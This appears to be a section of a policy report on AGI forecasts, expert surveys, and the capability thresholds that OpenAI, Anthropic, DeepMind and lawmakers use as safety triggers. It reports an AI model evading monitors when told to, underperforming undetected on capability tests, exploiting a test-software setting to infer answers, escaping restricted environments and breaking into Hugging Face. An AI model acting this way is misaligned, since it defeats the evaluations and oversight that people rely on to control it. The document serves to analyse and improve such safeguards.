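The most direct evidence comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), which analysed 4,260 replies to a survey emailed in the summer of 2024 to people who had recently published AI papers. Asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent did neither. Respondents then answered an open question about the one thing that worried them most about AI.

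| Main worry | Among those who think AGI is inevitable | Among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

The first and last rows fit the idea that people who believe in AGI tend to fear superintelligence, while doubters tend to distrust the industry's claims. The privacy result doesn't fit, because privacy is a typical present-day harm that doubters should mention more often, but believers did. Believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Some people who believe AGI is coming are more afraid of catastrophe and others are more enthusiastic, so the belief alone is a poor guide to the policy a person will support.

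The survey did not define AGI, and it asked about inevitability rather than coherence. A researcher who disagreed that AGI is inevitable might think that AGI is a clear idea but impossible to build, or that the term is meaningless.

Each respondent could name only one worry, and only 3 percent of all respondents named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they infer from this that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. In the AI Impacts survey, which asked for probabilities, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as extinction. Somebody can believe that and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They put dangerous AI capabilities, which don't require AGI, among the five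 likely sources of the most severe harm in the next five years.

Among the 59 safety leaders, people with earlier AGI dates tended to give higher odds of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means timelines would account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. With so few people, the correlation falls just short of statistical significance. It could be stronger in a wider population, because nearly everyone at the meeting was already worried and a narrow range of views weakens any correlation. One critic of the survey guessed that the invited group represented about 30 percent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

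Timelines did correlate with one priority in this group. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned towards spending less. But the group's strongest shared preference, supported by 73 percent, was for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

Few surveys include questions about thresholds. The closest question in the AI Impacts survey was about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and, within five years, technological progress becomes more than ten times faster. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong. Grace and colleagues report the same median for 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. So AI researchers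 as a group came to expect very capable AI sooner without changing their view of what would follow.

None of these surveys includes a question about whether general intelligence is a single property. A survey that did, and that also covered thresholds and speed, could test which answer best predicts respondents' fears and priorities. Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. People might fear extinction because they believe in AGI, or they might have picked up both ideas from the same books and friends.

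### What divides the worried from the unworried

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants' agreement ratings for nine statements fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that someone could always switch off. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group wanted AGI sooner and considered catastrophic risks overstated.

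The clusters are loose, since Field linked two beliefs even when their correlation was as low as 0.25. They also concern control more than generality. One statement, that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, was close to the dispute over AGI, and 27 percent of respondents agreed with it. Safety researchers were more inclined to agree than academics, but only about ten safety researchers took part, most from a single fellowship programme.

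Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought that one can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random, and their views hardly changed. That result counts only slightly against the explanation, because a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind.

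In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to change minds about AI risk by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. In the results, published in 2024, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

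The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. The two sides were much closer when asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the worried group. Many sceptics accepted that AI might eventually become very powerful and do great harm. They disagreed with the worried group about how soon that would happen, whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

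These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group compared AI with the arrival of humans, which was disastrous for many large animals. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar conclusion from published arguments. They trace the dispute over whether AGI will transform society to assumptions about history and technological change, such as how far ahead anyone can predict and whether exponential trends continue. Intelligence realism may also play some part, because the comparison with animals treats intelligence as something that one species can have more of than another, but neither study measured how large that part is.

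In later surveys, the institute asked the same people on its panel to imagine different futures, which allows a different test. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Their median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if it could match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then. The estimate was five times as high with faster progress, but the two groups in the earlier study were about 170 times apart, so disagreement about the pace of AI is unlikely to explain most of that gap.

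*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the panel's slow scenario describes something close to AGI. If so, the factor of five compares two worlds with very capable AI and may understate the difference that AGI makes. The institute's first report also presented some answers as ordinary probabilities, although the question had asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario. The institute corrected the wording after critics complained.

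Economic forecasts more clearly separate what AI can do from its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year. People can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about how much it will affect the economy.

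### The three roots of one dispute

LeCun denies that general intelligence exists and also thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, so his case is useful for testing whether doubts about AGI explain optimism. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak and colleagues compared his arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast with those of the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. They found three "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two men settled everything else.

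| Question | LeCun's position | Yampolskiy's position |
|---|---|---|
| Will capability arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | Superintelligence will emerge gradually. | AI will keep improving, modify itself and meet people who want to misuse it. |
| Can good AI systems counter rogue ones? | Many good systems will hold them in check, much as spam filters block unwanted email. | A failure could be final. |
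| Do past countermeasures offer a guide? | Every technological breakthrough has led to new defences. | Extinction allows no second chance, unlike a security breach. |

Four further disagreements between the two men followed from the first root disagreement, which supports the idea that whether progress is gradual or sudden is a central issue. But whether general intelligence exists is not one of the root disagreements, so LeCun's best-known objection to AGI adds little to his case for optimism, and none of the arguments in the table depend on it.

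The pattern is similar across the whole debate about extinction. On average, 40 percent of the root disagreements between two opposing arguments concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and 11 percent values, which leaves about 4 percent for definitions. Two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments accepted all but four without reservation. But the guests of one podcast are an unusual sample, and the arguments people make in public may differ from the ones that convinced them.

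### Forecasts from DeepMind's founders

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

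On 25 November, Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses that term for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. Most people could not have discovered general relativity, so this is a much lower bar than the Einstein Test. Legg's forecast covers about 13 months, while Hassabis's points to 2028 or 2029. The two forecasts are compatible, since AI could reach typical human ability first and match the greatest scientists a year or two later. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is for a still higher bar.

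Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, which gives them early knowledge of its research and a reason to sound confident. Their dates are about two decades earlier than the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in spring 2026, so it matters which kind of forecaster has been more accurate so far.

### Whose forecasts have held up

Recent AI progress has mostly been closer to the forecasts of people who expected it to be fast. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted for six months ahead typically took between six and 18 months.

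The clearest forecasting miss is in mathematics. In 2023, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem within 27 years, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In late 2025, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

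The panel's forecasts for programming were also too slow. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one recent set of problems. In spring 2026, the experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80 percent success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

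The forecasters who expected AI to outperform humans at every cognitive task by 2030 did better. Their median predictions for 2025 benchmark scores were about right, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes many of them as junior AI professionals and reports that three quarters put the chance that AI this capable would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10 percent.

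Their record is a good reason to take their near-term capability forecasts more seriously than those of people who repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred. It is a weaker reason to accept their date of 2030, because benchmarks mostly leave out open-ended work. It gives little support to their estimates of catastrophe, since someone can predict test scores very well and still be wrong about whether AI will develop dangerous goals or whether people could stop it.

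## How companies have used AGI and specific capabilities as triggers

A company that ties money or duties to AGI needs some way to establish that it has arrived, while forecasters can argue about when it will come using only a loose definition. OpenAI and Microsoft tried for almost seven years to make AGI work as a contract trigger, then gave up. Meanwhile, AI companies wrote safety policies around capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in one dangerous field. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 allows a comparison of the two approaches, because OpenAI's president called the model AGI and the company rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity.

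### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only definition OpenAI had published was in its 2018 charter, which described AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition. The charter doesn't list the kinds of work or explain how to measure performance.

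Under a 2023 agreement, according to documents described by The Information, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to verify than general intelligence, but they also depend on prices, costs and competition. A system that outperformed every scientist might never earn $100 billion if a rival sold an equally good one for less. The test had little to do with intelligence and instead made sure that investors got their money before they lost their rights.

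In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This prevented OpenAI from ending those rights simply by announcing AGI. But people still disagreed about what AGI means, so the verdict could have depended on who sat on the panel.

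On 27 April 2026, the companies replaced the clause with fixed dates, which require no definition of AGI and no panel. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. The renegotiation therefore doesn't mean that the companies had decided AGI was incoherent. But both companies said they wanted more clarity and predictability, which a payment that could stop on a disputed date doesn't provide.

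### The charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter contains another trigger based on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The aim is to prevent a final race that leaves no time for safety precautions. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition.

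There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on the promise. Shane Legg, who helped found DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals, forecasts a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. His forecast doesn't clearly meet the condition, because Minimal AGI is a lower bar than the charter's definition and he doesn't specify which company will succeed. OpenAI would also have to judge that Google DeepMind's project was value-aligned and safety-conscious. If Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can reach it first.

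The promise makes most sense on the threshold view. If AGI is a point after which everything changes, companies have a strong reason to cooperate as they approach it. On the continuous view, there is no obvious moment at which OpenAI should stop competing, and a promise to help "close to AGI" may never take effect.

### Domains, levels, tests and safeguards

To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a serious harm and identifies the abilities a model would need to make that harm much more likely. It then tests for those abilities and strengthens its safeguards if the model has them, without having to decide whether the model is generally intelligent.

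OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains. Each covers risks that are plausible, measurable and severe, where "severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could not have created these risks with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it could create a new kind.

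| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or can carry out the full production process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits significant flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction |
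| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer | Fully automates AI research |

A model rated High needs safeguards against severe harm before release, while a model rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. Experts can then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including the test scores, and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

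Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could help people with basic technical training produce known weapons and one for systems that could replace the few experts able to develop new ones. Another applies to systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. The last is for automated research and development. The sabotage threshold depends not only on a system's abilities but also on how much people rely on it and what access they give it, so it partly addresses Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that risk arguments confuse capability with power.

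Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans for itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. For the weapons threshold it has already reached, its own plan includes filters on dangerous requests, checks on trusted users and protection of the model's weights. For the automated research threshold, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even the best-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal its models. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

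The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. It also addresses models that might undermine human control. Early-warning tests have alert thresholds below the critical levels to give the company time to prepare. When a model reaches a critical level, the framework calls for tighter security and a review of the safety case before release.

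These lists overlap but are not the same. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the domain in which OpenAI rated Astra Critical. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, while DeepMind tracks manipulation. The same model could therefore trigger different duties at different companies. Capability thresholds avoid a dispute over what general intelligence means, but someone still has to choose which capabilities to include.

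### Whether automated research brings generality back

The thresholds for automated AI research come closest to AGI. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if automation had probably helped double the rate of AI progress and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

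In the policy's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies "effective compute" by 9. At twice that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, multiplying effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81.

This reintroduces generality in two ways. First, Anthropic wants to know how fast "aggregate capabilities" are improving, and an aggregate needs weights, just as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Second, Anthropic justifies the threshold by arguing that faster AI research could quickly lead to dangerous advances in several other fields, such as weapons development and robotics.

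But a system could cross the threshold without being AGI. It could have the programming, planning and judgment about experiments that a research team needs, and still be bad at teaching or law. An intelligence pluralist can therefore accept the threshold as a warning about one unusually important occupation.

Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has also "proven difficult to operationalize". In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was contributing a great deal but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. This is close to the threshold but does not establish whether it has been crossed, because Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest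 extended period before AI contributed significantly to research, and also has to judge what caused the change and what will follow.

OpenAI's High threshold is less ambitious, and Astra has not reached it. One test used 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 percent, below the indicative threshold, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). So on the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", OpenAI judged that Astra was not yet as useful to its researchers as a strong mid-career engineer would be. If AGI means what the charter says, this rating casts at least some doubt on Brockman's claim.

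### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The Astra case began with a different model, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and some experts asked whether the company had already crossed its own Critical threshold. The threshold's wording left room for reasonable people to reach different ratings. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the break-in did not qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

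OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the break-in to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It suspended any work on Astra that did not meet its new security standards and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

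These precautions took computing power and slowed development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models needed. OpenAI expected staff to stop the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August after putting new requirements in place.

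OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In laboratory tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system, and had compromised both without expert guidance. Results from Irregular, an outside testing company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

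OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Whether Astra met it depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. To its credit, OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but another company with the same results could have chosen a less cautious one.

The rating affected who could use the model and for what. OpenAI released Astra first to business customers in Daybreak, its restricted-access programme, with a version for paying ChatGPT users to follow. Constantin reports that both versions blocked the most advanced cyber capabilities. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, compared with 92 percent for approved defenders with wider access. Some defensive work therefore became slower or impossible for users without that access.

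Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security restrictions, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring was one of the main protections that the Critical rating brought in, so the model's progress had partly weakened the safeguards it triggered.

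Brockman's statement about AGI had no comparable effect. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared it with the charter's definition of AGI, but the charter did not require OpenAI to do anything if its president declared AGI. According to Siegler, when reporters asked Brockman whether he was making a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. Under the earlier terms of October 2025, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and if the panel had confirmed it, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's research methods.

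The contrast supports using specific thresholds, but it can't prove that they work better than AGI would. OpenAI had removed the consequences of declaring AGI before Astra's release, so the case doesn't test an AGI trigger with duties attached. OpenAI might also have delayed Astra even without a Critical threshold, because the Hugging Face break-in had already embarrassed the company and led to a training pause. Cybersecurity also suits specific thresholds unusually well, because testers can check whether an attack succeeded, whereas they can't safely run an equivalent test of whether a model could help start a pandemic.

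The release also doesn't show that the safeguards were sufficient. That would require knowing what people would have done with a less restricted Astra and whether anyone later gets past the restrictions. The case does show that a company will sometimes give its own model a rating that burdens the company.

### Tests that rule a level out

Someone who believes that danger begins at a certain level of capability will want a test that any dangerous model would pass. If a model fails the test, the developer can rule out the danger and release the model without extra safeguards. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed this logic by allowing a model to keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

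Failing a test is good evidence only if the model was really trying and the testers gave it the right tools. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since better software or more time might reveal greater ability. Refusals are a further problem. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a question that it could answer, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. Astra's results on the four tests for the High level in biology show how much this can matter:

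| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Whether Astra passes the multiple-choice test depends on how refusals are counted. Counting them as successes makes sense when the aim is to rule out danger, because an attacker might get around the refusals. Results also vary within a single field. Astra beat the virology threshold, which approximates the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but fell short of the equivalent threshold for published procedures. OpenAI combined the evidence and treated Astra as High.

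A few failures also rule out less than they seem to. If a model has a probability p of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose Astra had one attempt at each of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A model with a 35 percent chance of success on each would fail all seven about 5 percent of the time, so seven failures rule out only success rates above about 35 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out rates above 0.5 percent with the same confidence, testers would need about 600 failures and no successes. Even a rate that low may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

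Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired its old tests for High cybersecurity capability because recent models get nearly everything right, and it thinks two of the four biology tests above may have reached the same point. Once every new model passes a test, that test can no longer rule out dangerous capability, so the developer must either find a harder one or assume the model is dangerous.

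Harder tests have problems too. OpenAI used to check for Critical biology skills partly by asking models to identify the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. Some early versions of Astra inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one answer was correct. The final version scored zero, compared with 7.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI retired the test. For the replacements, it set provisional thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. The thresholds reflect the experts' best guess about where danger begins, and OpenAI admits that setting them is difficult.

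The most troubling possibility is that a model fails a capability test on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This is not evidence that Astra hid its abilities in the real tests. But if future models can underperform undetected without being pushed, a low score will become weaker evidence of safety just as the models become more capable.

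In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage. OpenAI similarly strengthened Astra's safeguards before confirming the rating. Both companies treated uncertainty near a threshold as a reason for caution.

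### Trends, margins and retesting

On the continuous view, a model just below a threshold is nearly as dangerous as one just above it. If so, developers should track how fast a capability is growing, act while it is still some way below the level that worries them, and test often enough that no model crosses that gap unnoticed. The gap must be at least as large as the amount the capability can grow between tests. The table below gives this growth for time horizons, using the same formula as for growth during testing. The last column shows when a developer would have to act if danger began at a horizon of 100 hours, a number invented for the example.

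| Time between tests | Growth at the older pace (doubling every 7 months) | Growth at the recent pace (doubling every 3.6 months) | Act at the recent pace when the horizon reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 83 hours |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 56 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 31 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 10 hours |

With tests every six months, the margin must cover about 3.2-fold growth. A developer that kept the 1.8-fold margin suited to the older pace would use it up in about three months and could then be above the danger level for the next three months without knowing it.

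The margin must also allow for measurement error and the time it takes to build safeguards. OpenAI took almost four weeks to go from its warning about Astra to the release. Adding one month to a six-month interval raises the required margin from 3.2 to 3.8. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, the margin doubles to 7.7, and the developer in the example would have to act when the measured horizon reaches 13 hours.

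Anthropic used to have a sixfold buffer in effective compute, set by its original policy so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. In a later Anthropic example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and at that pace a sixfold buffer would last almost ten months. If growth were twice as fast, or ninefold in six months, the buffer would last less than five months.

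Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise number. It also lengthened the maximum interval between its main tests from three months to six, though a fourfold rise in effective compute would still trigger an earlier test. The three-month interval had led staff to rush the tests instead of improving them, which is a real drawback of frequent testing. But in the same review, Anthropic called the missing buffer a minimal risk partly because capability was then improving smoothly with scale, and it noted that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The faster progress of 2026 strengthens the case for numbers.

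Developers can reduce the cost of testing by running quick automated tests often to track growth in capabilities. They can then run the slower, more expensive tests, which establish what the model can do, only when a trend approaches a threshold. DeepMind's alert thresholds work roughly this way. Developers also need to retest released models, since new tools can make an old model more capable. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the software around it.

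Trend tracking also requires choosing a level, because a margin is useful only if somebody knows roughly where danger begins. The trend must also be in the right ability. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the number of Irregular's challenges solved rose by a factor of two and a half, but the two models scored almost the same, 0.529 and 0.528, on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells will assemble. Applying the general trend to both fields would have underestimated the change in the first and overestimated it in the second.

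Averages can also hide sudden changes. On an OpenAI test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. A tenfold rise from one model to the next would exceed most safety margins. The test may exaggerate the underlying improvement because it scores each target as all or nothing, but whoever runs the system also cares about whether an escape succeeds. Such jumps are a reason to test at every large step in training, regardless of the testing schedule.

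OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also moves away from a single check before release by setting out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model that can attack other computers is dangerous as soon as it runs, so testing it just before release is too late.

### Thresholds that companies revise themselves

Tests and margins offer little protection if a company can move the threshold when a model gets close. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. To use the new clause, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it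 has met most of these conditions.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI stopped the work that did not meet its new controls and let the rest continue. Whether this counted as the promised halt depends on whether the controls it announced that August were specific enough.

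OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, and the documents for Astra's release still used the 2025 definition of Critical. So OpenAI was designing its response when the model that needed it already existed. It is also disputed who was doing this work, as the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

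Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since the February 2026 version, Anthropic has committed to a delay mainly when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs to match them. It remains free to pause at other times.

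Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, it may leave the frontier to careless ones. This argument has some force, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. However, each company can use it to justify continuing while it waits for the others. A threshold that leads to a pause only when competitors behave well gives the least protection in a race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

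Some revision is unavoidable, since keeping a rule that nobody knew how to follow would have achieved little. Anthropic found in a 2024 review that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had not designed some others to establish the sixfold buffer. Companies have also tightened their rules. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category in 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

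If companies applied both the old and new rules to their next model and published both results, outside reviewers could see whether the new wording had changed the safeguards. That would make it easier to tell whether companies had changed the rules to improve them or for their own convenience. Anthropic already promises an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed its automated research threshold and leaves out important information. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed that threshold, and it concedes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

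## What laws and policy proposals use as triggers

A company can't rewrite a trigger set by statute when its own model gets close to meeting it. Legislators still need triggers that officials can check, and so far they have avoided using AGI as one. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), two of the main laws on advanced AI now in force, base their triggers on computation, revenue, uses and injuries instead. Some bills and draft treaties define superintelligence, but none is law.

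*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, suggests judging any trigger by how early and how easily someone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check the result. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it learns the model's test scores only after training and the model's effect on society only after release, when it is too late to choose the training data more carefully. Outside checks matter because companies may decide that a law doesn't cover them. New York City requires employers to publish audits of automated hiring tools but leaves them to decide whether their tools count. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audits from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked.

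| Trigger | Example | What officials can observe | View of intelligence it presumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act: more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Number of calculations, even before training | More training raises ability in general, which is close to realism |
| Generality | EU AI Act: "general-purpose AI model" | Range of tasks a model can do | Breadth is real, but it needs no single scale |
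| Developer size | SB 53: revenue above $500 million | Company accounts | None |
| Specific capability | SB 53: thresholds that large developers set for themselves | Test results, once a model exists | Abilities can be dangerous one at a time, which suits pluralism |
| Use | EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | What a product is for | Risk depends on context, which suits pluralism |
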